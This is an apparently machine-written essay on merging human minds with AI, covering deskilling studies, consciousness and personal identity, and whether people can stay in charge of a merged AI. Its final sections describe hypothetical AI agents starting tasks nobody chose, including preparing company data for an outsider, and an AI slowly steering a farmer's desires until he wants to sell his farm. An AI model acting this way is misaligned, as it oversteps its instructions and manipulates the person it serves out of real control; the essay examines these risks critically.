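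There is also little practical reason to build a link that might let the architect share the AI's experience, since she doesn't need one to send the AI requests and get answers back. Such a link would need very large numbers of two-way connections with her cortex and, on some theories, a different kind of computer at the other end. Nobody could tell her beforehand whether it would enlarge her mind, absorb it or leave it unchanged.

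## Would the conscious part shrink, or only be outgrown?

If engineers add a machine to a brain and leave the brain as it was, the conscious part is only outgrown. It does a smaller share of the work, but the person can still have every experience they could have before. The conscious part could shrink in two ways. People might lose abilities by leaving them to the machine, or surgeons might replace brain tissue with devices that don't support experience. Relying on tools seems to weaken some skills, though the evidence is mixed and losing a skill rarely means losing much experience. Replacement is more dangerous because it could end experience altogether, and nobody can reliably test whether it would.

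A woman who translates Portuguese novels might merge with an AI and go on translating two novels a year while the AI translated thousands of other books. She might instead leave all the translating to the AI and slowly forget her Portuguese. Or she might have a stroke, and surgeons might replace the damaged language areas of her brain with a device.

### Why a smaller share takes nothing away

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the translator's brain does 100 units of work a day and that she experiences a fixed part of it.

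| Stage | Brain's work | Machine's work | Brain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Machine added | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Machine grows tenfold | 100 | 9,000 | 1.1% |
| Brain hands over a fifth of its tasks | 80 | 9,020 | 0.9% |
| Devices replace more of the brain | 50 | 9,050 | 0.5% |

Adding the machine cuts the brain's share from 100% to 10%, but she loses nothing. When she later hands over a fifth of her brain's tasks, the share barely changes, even though her brain has lost something for the first time. A power cut at the data centre would return the share to 100% without giving her any new experiences. The share is therefore a poor measure of how much she experiences.

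An added machine can still change what she experiences, because she can attend to only a little at a time. If she spends an hour reading the AI's reports, she can't spend that hour reading novels. But this replaces one experience with another, as using a phone already does.

### Drivers and doctors who rely on a tool

People who use satellite navigation hand over a skill. In 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested how well 50 regular drivers could find their way through virtual places without help. Those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory. When the researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, the heaviest users' spatial memory had declined the most. Thirteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, and people whose memory is getting worse may start to use satellite navigation more.

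An earlier brain-imaging experiment suggests how the decline might happen. In 2017, Amir-Homayoun Javadi, Hugo Spiers and colleagues had 24 people find their way around a simulation of Soho in London. Activity in the hippocampus varied with the number of options each new street offered when people chose their own route, but not when they followed instructions. If the brain stops working out the street network whenever a device gives directions, it gets no practice at doing so.

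*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the best-known workplace evidence, a study of 19 doctors in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. In late 2021 their four centres introduced an AI that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, but the doctors had it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after it arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before, and in 22.4% of 648 after. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

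This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could strongly affect what they found. Still, the detection rate fell even though more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised it.

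*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this Polish study. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), did not find the same effect. The trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

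| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse afterwards than before. But three of the seven did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, which suggests that they may not have relied on it much. If so, removing it would have had little effect on them.

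The two studies may both be right. When the Polish doctors' unaided results fell, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. A merged person would be more like the Polish doctors, because the AI would stay in use, and any weakness would show whenever the connection failed.

### The ChatGPT essay study and its critics

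Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools. Electrodes on the scalp measured connectivity, roughly how strongly activity in one part of the brain influenced activity in another. Connectivity was weakest in the ChatGPT group, whose members also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting what they had just written. The researchers called these effects "cognitive debt".

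In a fourth session, 18 people returned and switched conditions, so former ChatGPT users now wrote without help. This session provides weaker evidence of lost skill than the headlines suggested. The former ChatGPT users had lower brain connectivity than practised unaided writers had reached, but higher than those writers had shown in their first session. Kosmyna and colleagues also report that teachers gave the former ChatGPT users' essays high marks.

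Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also object to how the researchers counted brain connections. A connection counted as "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so fewer significant connections did not necessarily mean less brain activity. The search-engine group quoted its own essays as well as the group without tools did, although the debt theory predicts that any outside help should do some harm.

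People remember sentences better when they compose them than when they paste them in. What people did that afternoon is therefore a simpler explanation for the trouble with quoting, which does not show that ChatGPT had damaged their memory.

### What 2026 has added

Larger randomised experiments show that a few minutes of AI help can make people do worse straight afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online to solve fraction problems or answer reading questions. Some had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems, which people could skip without penalty.

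| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the gap. The researchers excluded people who couldn't solve three of the early problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. The second experiment tested people before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

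Working alone probably felt harder because the participants had missed some practice and got used to quick answers. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget how to do fractions. Liu and colleagues tested people only right after removing the AI, so they don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

Other experiments suggest that it matters how much of the thinking people do themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that AI help gave people no reliable advantage in later rounds of a game they played alone. People who often explained their reasoning to the AI did better afterwards than people who had never had AI help. But people who had used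 AI rated their success in the unaided round more highly, so they might not have noticed if they had learned nothing.

Some people never acquire the skill. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Lenharo also reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their case is the closest of these to a lasting merger because they had relied on the system for so long.

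A lost skill may not matter if nobody needs it again. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, told an audience that he used to worry about young colleagues trained on keyhole and robotic surgery who did not know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* that fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Similarly, the translator could let her Portuguese lapse if she were sure the AI would always be available and that she would never want to check its work.

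### Is a lost skill a lost experience?

Losing a skill usually doesn't mean losing conscious experience. A doctor who misses an adenoma during a colonoscopy still sees the bowel on the screen, and a driver who can't find the way home still sees the streets. The doctor has lost some skill at spotting adenomas, and the driver has lost some skill at working out a route. Gaining a skill can even remove experience, since a learner notices every gear change and a practised driver hardly notices any. A practised driver who gets rusty will start to notice them again.

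But some experiences depend on a skill. If the translator forgets her Portuguese, she will still hear the same sounds when a friend from Lisbon tells a joke, but the joke will no longer be funny to her. The philosopher Galen Strawson compares a Frenchman and an Englishman who knows no French, both listening to the same news in French. He argues that understanding has a feel of its own, so they have different experiences. Other philosophers think the difference comes only from the images and emotions the words call up, and from how the listener divides up the sounds. On either view, the listener who understands has an experience the other lacks.

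A merged person who handed over many skills might therefore have a narrower range of experiences without being any less conscious. They would be awake for as many hours, and their pains and pleasures could be as strong as ever. Whether they were worse off would depend partly on what they did with the time this freed, which the translator might spend learning the cello.

### Schneider's warning about replacing the brain

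Replacing brain tissue could remove the capacity for experience. In a 2019 Financial Times op-ed, quoted by Robitzki in *Scientist*, Susan Schneider warned that Musk's plan could amount to "suicide for the human mind". Her warning depends on two worries, that chips might not support experience and that a person might not survive without their brain. If either is right, replacing the whole brain would end the person's conscious life.

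In *The Future of the Mind* (2019), Schneider says it is too early to tell whether chips can be conscious, and that one kind of chip might support consciousness where another fails. In *AI and the future of your mind* (2020), she also supports implants for people with severe memory loss or complete paralysis.

The word "suicide" fits "Merge", Schneider's imagined transfer of a whole mind to the cloud, much better than it fits anything Neuralink has built. Neuralink's electrodes sit among the neurons and leave nearly all of them in place. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) recommends that AI supplement intact brain tissue rather than replace it, and Musk's "tertiary layer" would do that. But age and illness could gradually turn a supplement to the brain into a replacement for it. If the translator had a stroke, she would have a strong reason to accept a replacement part,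 and perhaps another ten years later.

Schneider proposes testing whether chips can support experience by replacing one region of the brain at a time. Suppose surgeons remove a damaged area that a patient needs to see colour and put a chip in its place. If the patient says colours have come back, the chip may be able to support that part of experience. If the patient still sees only grey however well engineers design the chip, that kind of chip may be the wrong material. Surgeons could then try other regions in other patients.

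This test has the same weakness as Watanabe's plan to replace a whole hemisphere, because a chip that sends exactly the right signals will lead the patient to say "that's red" whether or not they experience red. If it sends different signals, the patient may report a loss, but then the chip was a poor copy, and its material may not be the cause. Schneider could answer that experience affects what the brain does, so a chip without it could never send exactly the right signals. That may be true, but the test depends on it and can't establish it.

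### Chalmers's fading-qualia argument

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a person's reports could not diverge in this way from their qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

1. Imagine that surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips, each of which responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did.
2. At every stage the person behaves as before and makes the same judgements, including judgements like "I see bright red".
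3. If the person had no experience once every neuron was a chip, their experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded gradually.
4. It is unlikely to have vanished suddenly, because then a single neuron out of some 86 billion would make the difference between vivid experience and none.
5. It is also unlikely to have faded. Halfway through, the person would be seeing a dull pink while sincerely believing that they saw bright red, although nothing was wrong with their attention or reasoning.
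6. So the person with a brain made of chips would probably still be conscious.

Chalmers thinks fading is conceivable, so he doesn't offer this as a logical proof, but he sees no good reason to believe it would happen in our world. In a companion argument, he imagines a switch between a piece of brain and its chip copy. If the two produced different experiences, someone flipping the switch would see red turn to blue and back without noticing any change. Chalmers finds this just as implausible, and concludes that the chips would give the person the same experiences as before, not merely some experiences.

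The fifth premise is the easiest to doubt, because people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind after damage to the visual cortex but insist they can see. Chalmers could reply that brain damage affects these patients' judgement, whereas the person in his example has none. Supporters of integrated information theory would reject the argument anyway, since they hold that two systems can behave identically and differ completely in experience.

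If the argument works, a device that did exactly what the translator's language areas did before her stroke would preserve her experience, whatever the device was made of. Schneider would then be wrong to worry about the material of an exact copy.

But a merger is meant to change what the mind can do. Someone who buys Schneider's "Human Calculator" wants to know at once that 4,831 × 977 is 4,719,887. Before the operation, they would have worked it out in steps, carrying digits, and experienced some of that effort. Now the answer just arrives, and they will say so. Their report matches their experience, so there is nothing odd for Chalmers's fifth premise to rule out. They no longer experience working out the answer, but neither does anyone who uses a calculator.

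The argument also requires each chip to fit into the brain's own loops, with the right timing. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds. A server that far away could not replace individual neurons that respond to one another faster than that. It could take over a whole task and send back the result, but then the exchanges between neurons involved in that task would no longer happen in the brain. Chalmers's argument does not establish that the person would still experience the task in that case.

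It also gives no reason to expect their other experiences to fade. Adding an AI to an intact brain replaces no neurons, so the person doesn't need the reassurance of Chalmers's argument. That argument matters only to people who would give up working brain tissue. It can reassure them only if the replacement is an exact copy, which is of little use to someone who wants to be smarter.

### Would the enhanced being be the same person?

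Experience might continue after a merger but belong to someone else. Turner and Schneider treat this as a separate problem and think it is the harder one. Schneider hopes tests with chips will settle whether consciousness survives, but no such test could show who survives, because a perfect copy of the translator would also remember her childhood and sincerely claim to be her.

The answer depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and the main theories disagree.

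| Theory | What makes you the same person | AI added to an intact brain | Brain gradually replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based | The same living brain | You probably survive | You die at some point |
| Psychological | Continuing memories, beliefs and character | You survive if enough of these continue | You survive if enough of these continue |
| Soul | The same soul | Depends on whether the soul stays | Depends on whether the soul stays |
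| No self | Nothing does | There was never a self to survive | There was never a self to survive |

People who want to merge often favour a version of the psychological theory in which the mind is like software and can run on any hardware. Turner and Schneider object that a program is an abstract thing, like an equation, whereas a mind exists in time and causes things to happen. This overlooks the fact that a program running on a particular computer does both. Their stronger objection is that if a pattern of memories and character makes someone who they are, a machine could make two copies of the translator, and both would have an equal claim to be her. They can't both be her, because they are two people.

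Some philosophers add that a person must be able to tell a connected story of their life. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, which record a person's day with a wearable camera. Software can then arrange the pictures into a story. A lifelog might preserve memories that the person would otherwise lose, which should strengthen their identity according to the psychological theory. But if software chooses which events matter and how they fit together, the result is closer to a biography than an autobiography. An AI inside the head could do this far more thoroughly, and the person might come to accept its version as their own.

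Those who expect to survive a merger usually reply that it would be gradual. Chalmers made the case in 2010 with a man called Dave, whose doctors replace 1% of his brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Dave plainly survives the first month. If he also survives each later month, he is still Dave after 100 months, when none of his original brain is left. The argument has some support from ordinary life, because brains replace most of their molecules over the years and nobody thinks this kills people.

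Schneider can answer that small losses add up. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but taking enough of them does. On the brain-based theory, Dave's survival in the first month shows only that a person can live with 99% of a brain. Replacing molecules is also different, because living cells do the repairs and the brain remains a brain throughout. Schneider told Horgan that she would prefer slow, biological enhancements, though she might take a chance on chips if a brain tumour gave her only a month to live.

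The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a different reply in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that the question of whether the person at the end is the same may have no definite answer and doesn't matter much. He thought people should care about whether their memories, intentions and character carry on, which is a matter of degree. Suppose the translator keeps 90% of these from each year to the next, and is as likely to lose old ones as new ones. She will always feel like nearly the same person as the year before, but after twenty years only about 12% of what she started with will remain (0.9²⁰). For Parfit, the chain of small changes preserves something, but her direct links to her earlier self have become weak, and faster change would weaken them sooner.

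Parfit's reply removes the fear that one particular chip would kill the translator, but it doesn't make gradual merging safe. She might still care a great deal that so little of her would be left. An added AI could cause this loss without any surgery on her brain tissue, by steadily changing what she believed and wanted. A brain-based theorist would say she had survived, because her brain was intact, while Parfit would say most of what mattered had gone.

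Philosophers disagree about whether a person would still exist after a brain enhancement, so Turner and Schneider want regulators to make sellers tell customers about the dispute, as drug companies have to disclose side effects. The comparison is imperfect because a clinical trial, which can count strokes, couldn't detect that a customer had ceased to exist, since whoever woke up after the operation would report feeling fine.

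## Could a person direct a mind whose workings they do not experience?

A person probably could, because people already direct many things without experiencing how they work. A patient can choose between two operations without sharing the surgeon's thoughts, and a minister can run a department of thousands. To stay in charge, they need to be able to refuse a plan, understand it in outline, change its aim and leave without ruinous losses, and a person merged with an AI would need the same powers. But the AI could leave all of these powers in place and still end up in charge by changing what the person wants, and nobody yet has a reliable defence against that.

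### Humans as a source of will

Musk gave the best reply to the passenger claim in 2024, when Fridman asked what use humans would be to a superintelligent species. Musk said they might be a "source of will", or purpose. In his view, the clever cortex mostly serves the appetites of the limbic system, and phones and computers already help, for example through the dating app Tinder. An AI would serve the limbic system too, and if things went well, it might simply be trying to make the human limbic system happy.

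The reply is somewhat convincing, because intelligence does not supply aims by itself. A route planner can find the quickest way to Leeds, but the traveller decides whether to go. If people supplied the joined system's aims, they would still have an important role in it, even if they did very little of its thinking.

But the comparison works only if something would keep the AI serving the person as the cortex serves the limbic system, and Musk did not say what that would be. In the brain, the two develop together in one body. Hunger and pain reach the cortex whether or not they are welcome, and reward signals shape what it learns from birth. Neither can leave, and both die if the body starves. (The division is also less clean than Musk suggests, since many anatomists count parts of the cortex as limbic.)

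Even with all these ties to the limbic system, the cortex does not reliably carry out limbic drives. People fast for their beliefs and take vows of celibacy. They also use contraception, which lets them enjoy sex while preventing the pregnancies that sexual desire evolved to produce. Musk cited the fact that most human sex is for pleasure as evidence of how much effort the cortex devotes to satisfying the limbic system. It is equally good evidence that the cortex can satisfy a desire without fulfilling its evolutionary function.

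An AI would have none of these ties unless engineers built them. Developers could train it on signs of satisfaction read directly from the user's brain, but it would learn to do whatever produced those signs. Stimulating a pleasure circuit might produce them more easily than helping the user live well.

The limbic system doesn't direct the cortex much, since it can't follow the cortex's plans or compare two careers. A house cat is in a similar position. Its hunger sends the owner to the shop, so the cat is a source of will for that trip, but it doesn't influence whether the household moves to Spain. Musk proposed merging as the alternative to living like a house cat, but an AI that only kept people's limbic systems happy would give them much the same life.

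Fridman objected that human will includes more than appetite, such as the wish to relieve suffering. Musk agreed that some goals are more "cerebral" and gave his own interest in understanding the universe as an example. His reply depends on such goals. A man who craves a bet but has resolved to stop gambling has two wills, and an AI that served only the craving would be working against him. Humans can be a source of will in a sense worth having only if the AI follows their considered aims over their appetites when the two conflict.

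### Otto's notebook

Another reply is that the AI would be part of the person's mind rather than a separate servant. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that a mind can include things outside the head. Their first example is the video game Tetris, where turning a falling piece with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a piece will fit, so they are using it to think. If an implant turned the piece, we would count that as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

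Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. The philosopher Gertler considers this second step more contentious than the first.

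Four features make Otto's case convincing:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. A brief loss of access doesn't matter, since Inga keeps her beliefs even while asleep.

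"The Extended Mind" argues that a notebook can be part of the mind of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on it to remember where things are. The paper does not claim that his experience extends into the notebook, and describes it as far from plausible that consciousness leaves the head in such cases. If the paper is right, Otto decides where to go even though he does not experience all of his mind. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to direct a merged mind, although Otto's notebook never suggests a different destination, as an AI might.

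### Would an AI that plans count as part of the mind?

Clark applied the argument to generative AI in 2025. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he holds that an AI system can in principle be part of a person's thinking, but that people will need "extended cognitive hygiene", the habit of judging carefully which mental work to leave to a machine. In an interview quoted by Downes, he says he expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalised AI, but that outside information must be properly integrated with what the "bio-core" knows.

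Suppose a woman has an implanted AI that plans her finances. It is always there and answers at once, so it meets the first two conditions better than a notebook does. The third condition is that she accepts its answers automatically. Margondai and colleagues point out that people who use language models well don't do this, so for them the AI is "consulted, not extended". The woman's AI is likewise an adviser if she checks each plan. Accepting every plan would give it a better claim to be part of her mind, but she would no longer control what it does.

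The AI fails Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition, that the person consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past. Otto wrote the address in his notebook himself, but nobody has endorsed a plan that the AI made a second ago. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, and a planning AI would constantly add entries of that kind.

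It may also matter who starts the process. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a chatbot that answers questions using Clark's own writings. A separate app fetched the relevant passages and gave them to the language model, which played no part in starting the search. Otto, by contrast, decides for himself to open his notebook. Paul Smart, the lead author, therefore doubts that the passages extend the model in the way the notebook extends Otto, though his co-authors do not all agree that this difference matters. If we apply his test to people, an AI that works only when its user asks is a better candidate for part of her mind than one that starts work unasked.

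Clark wrote that in an extended mind the biological organism remains the core and "currently the most active element". *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes this and then proposes the reverse, a machine at the centre with people as its extensions. If the woman's AI planned all day and consulted her twice, the second description might fit better. So even if she and the AI formed one mind, she might not be directing it.

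### Six tasks and a cup of coffee

Conduit, a company working on turning thoughts into text, wants people to instruct AI agents through a headband that reads brain activity without surgery. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Conduit researcher Naomi Bashkansky (2026) imagines a morning at work in 2027. She calls the sketch optimistic but highly plausible, though she has a professional interest in it coming true.

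At nine o'clock she puts on the headband and looks over what an AI agent has produced since the day before. She spends about ten seconds each on a plot, a paragraph and some equations. After each one, Conduit's model turns her vague thoughts into a written command. She has switched on automatic sending, so the command goes straight to OpenAI's Codex, which assigns it to another agent. More agents start work as she thinks about the results, and another starts while she makes coffee.

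| What she was thinking | What an agent started to do | Who chose the task |
|---|---|---|
| Confused by the plot's labels | Relabel the plot and describe each line | The software, from her reaction |
| Annoyed by a paragraph's style | Rewrite the paragraph | The software, from her reaction |
| Curious about some symbols | Explain the equations in cleaner notation | The software, from her reaction |
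| Wondering whether a mathematical technique might help | Work on the idea | The software, from her question |
| Deciding to make slides for her team | Make the slides | She did |
| Recalling what to say at tomorrow's lunch with a job candidate | Update a plot of the company's data | The software |

She made only one of these six choices outright. The first three are still fairly harmless, because the reactions were hers and she would probably have asked for the same remedies. A good human assistant might do the same on seeing her frown. But she might have preferred to work through the confusing plot herself, since her confusion could be a sign of a mistake in it.

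The lunch is more troubling. She was thinking about what to say to the candidate, and Codex decided to update a plot before she showed it. The sketch leaves unclear whether showing the plot was her idea. If it wasn't, the software went from helping with a conversation to preparing company data for an outsider while her thoughts were, in her words, "mostly empty".

*Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins the word "midtention" for the hybrid agency that arises when a person works very closely with a generative AI. The concept fits the middle of this table quite well. The person starts a thought, the AI completes it, and neither intended the result alone.

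Bashkansky compares the decoder to satellite navigation in a city, where the signal is too noisy to give an exact location but becomes useful when combined with a map and a planned route. If a driver leaves the route to look at a house for sale, though, a system that relies heavily on the map and route may still show the car on the main road. Her decoder would have the same trouble with an unusual thought, as speech implants do with unexpected words.

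### The same morning with confirmation

Suppose that nothing goes to Codex until she has read the command and approved it, the step earlier called authorisation. Her first three commands total 48 words, which she could read in five to nine seconds at 340 to 540 words a minute. If she also took two seconds to decide on each command, which is only a guess, authorisation would add 11 to 15 seconds to the half-minute she spent looking at the work. Authorisation for all six tasks would take less than half a minute.

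That is a short delay, given that the agent had been working on its main task for more than a day. It let her say no to the plot for the candidate, or tell the software that she was only wondering about the technique.

Confirming commands would become a serious burden if every glance produced one. One command every ten seconds for eight hours makes 2,880, and confirming them all would take three to four hours. She would soon start approving them without reading them. It might be better to let agents prepare anything on her computer but require her approval before they sent, published or deleted it. She would lose some control over how the agents used their time but would still control most of what affected other people.

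Confirmation would be harder in Bashkansky's version of 2030, where her encoded thoughts go directly to Codex without first becoming text, so that she can convey things like mental images. She would have no written command to check. Codex could tell her what it planned to do, but she could not compare its interpretation of her thought with a separate record of what she had meant. Bashkansky describes her future as one with a human in the loop, but if her thoughts are sent automatically, the human mainly supplies signals and cannot check a command before it takes effect.

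### Decoding inner speech

Automatic sending would be safer if software could tell a decision from a passing thought. The best evidence on this comes from *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025), a study of four people with electrodes in the motor cortex who had lost clear speech to ALS or a stroke. Silently saying a word produced much the same pattern of activity as trying to say it aloud, but weaker.

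The researchers then asked participants to imagine saying whole sentences and decoded them in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the system got 14%, 24% and 33% of words wrong for three participants. With 125,000 words, error rates ranged from 26% to 54% for the two participants tested. Participants liked using inner speech because it took less effort than trying to move their mouths.

People had been told to imagine these sentences, but the system also picked up some thought that they had not been told to put into words. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, a decoder restricted to numbers produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted. Freer thought was much harder to decode. When the researchers asked people to think about something like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish, and the system never accurately decoded complete, intelligible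 sentences.

Bashkansky's sketch assumes that a device outside the skull can decode thoughts much better than this, including thoughts she has not put into words. Conduit reports that its accuracy rises by about the same amount each time it collects ten times more data. Unless accuracy improves a great deal this way, the language model would have to supply most of each command.

Kunz and colleagues also tested two safeguards. For the first, meant for people who communicate by trying to speak, they trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This worked well on recordings, but they had not yet tried it live. The decoder may have benefited from a separate signal in the motor cortex that distinguishes trying to speak from only imagining it.

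The second safeguard is a mental password for people who use inner speech itself. The system ignores everything until the user silently says a keyword. In a live test with one participant, keyword detection was 98.75% accurate, or about one error in 80 tries. The password controls when the system listens but not which thoughts count as commands, so someone who unlocked it and forgot to lock it again would have the same problem as Bashkansky.

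A user might instead mark each command by thinking it more loudly. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, scanned eight people who silently repeated simple syllables, and found more activity in speech areas when the inner voice felt louder. Nobody has yet built a working control based on this. It would also need testing on each user, because results can differ greatly between people. In an earlier paper, *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, live decoding of eight silently spoken words was 79% accurate for one participant and 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

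### Four conditions for being in charge

Directing a mind involves more than confirming commands one at a time. Suppose a farmer merges with an AI that plans his planting, buys his seed and sells his crops, and he experiences almost none of this work. Whether he still runs the farm depends on four things.

He can refuse the AI's proposals. If it suggests selling the lower field and he says no, he keeps the field. The AI must not treat a moment of interest as consent, or bring the sale back next week as part of a larger plan.

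**He understands the plan in outline.** He has to know that the plan is to replace wheat with rapeseed, why, and what he would lose if the price forecasts were wrong, but he doesn't need to follow the forecasts themselves. Without the outline, he can't tell which plans to reject, so his power to refuse is of little use. The AI would probably write the outline, so he also needs a way to check it, for example by asking a rival company's AI or comparing last year's outline with what happened.

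**He can change the goal.** If he has a heart attack and decides he would rather have skylarks than profits, the plan has to change, including any parts already under way. Unlike the limbic system in Musk's comparison, a person can reconsider what he wants.

He should be able to disconnect the AI for a month without losing his farm. If he no longer knows how to price grain, he can't credibly threaten to disconnect, and his other powers weaken too.

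The last condition conflicts with the hope of becoming one mind. The more the AI takes over from the farmer's memory and judgement, the more he loses by switching it off. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that anyone who disrupts a system a person is reasoning with needs a justification in proportion to what they are cutting off. That would give the farmer some protection against a company that wanted to withdraw the service, but it wouldn't make it easier for him to leave. In Bashkansky's 2030, working without the headband is merely annoying. The farmer could preserve his ability to work without the AI by planning one field himself every year, even if it earned less.

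### When the AI shapes what the person wants

All four conditions take the farmer's wants as given. Suppose the AI finds that he is easier to satisfy when he wants simpler things. Each week it shows him a little more news of neighbours who have sold up, and it mentions flats near his daughter. After two years he wants to sell the farm. He meets all four conditions, because he can refuse the sale but has no wish to, he understands the plan, he set the new goal himself, and he could disconnect tomorrow, yet the AI has made the decision.

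*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that AI could erode a person's agency even if nobody meant it to. An AI aligned with a person's intent chooses the action it expects that person to rate most highly, given their goals. But the AI can influence both the goals and the ratings. It can succeed by doing what the person wants or by getting them to want something easier, and changing what they want becomes more attractive as their problems get harder. The person may still feel in control, because the feeling of authorship depends on whether results match intentions, not on where the intentions came from.

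Their simulations assume only that some goals are more rewarding or easier to achieve than others, and that each recommendation slightly changes how much the person values a goal. These small changes add up. If the farmer's interest in selling grew by 1% a week, to use an invented figure, it would nearly triple in two years (1.01¹⁰⁴ ≈ 2.8). In the simulations, the AI could change a person's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. This shows how such a change could happen, but not how often it happens to real people.

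Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to protect people's future options as a separate aim. They measure a person's agency as

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₙ)

where each g is a worthwhile goal open to the person, and f scores both how good it would be and how able they are to reach it. Suppose the farmer scores 5 for farming, 4 for starting a cheese business and 3 for moving near his daughter, a total of 12. A plan to specialise in one crop would raise farming to 11 but cut each of the others to 1. The total rises to 13, so the plan looks good although it has nearly closed off two of his three futures.

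To prevent this, the formula multiplies the score of any goal that gets worse by a penalty, ζ. If ζ is 0.2, the plan scores 11 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 11.4. That is less than 12, so the AI should reject it. But the formula fails in the most serious case. If a plan raised farming to 13 and destroyed the other two goals completely, their scores would be zero with or without the penalty, so the plan would score 13 and pass. A penalty on the size of each loss would avoid this.

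A harder problem is who does the scoring. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems will increasingly have to do it, because people can't foresee all the effects of a complicated plan. The farmer's AI would then decide which of his options were worth keeping, and that is a large part of running his life.

They also argue that AI aligned with intent will necessarily end up changing what people want. This is too strong, because the outcome depends on how developers train the AI. If developers judged it only by the goals the farmer had before it began to influence him, it would gain nothing by changing them. But it would also ignore that he changed his mind after his heart attack. It can be impossible to tell from the outside whether a person has reconsidered or been steered by an AI.

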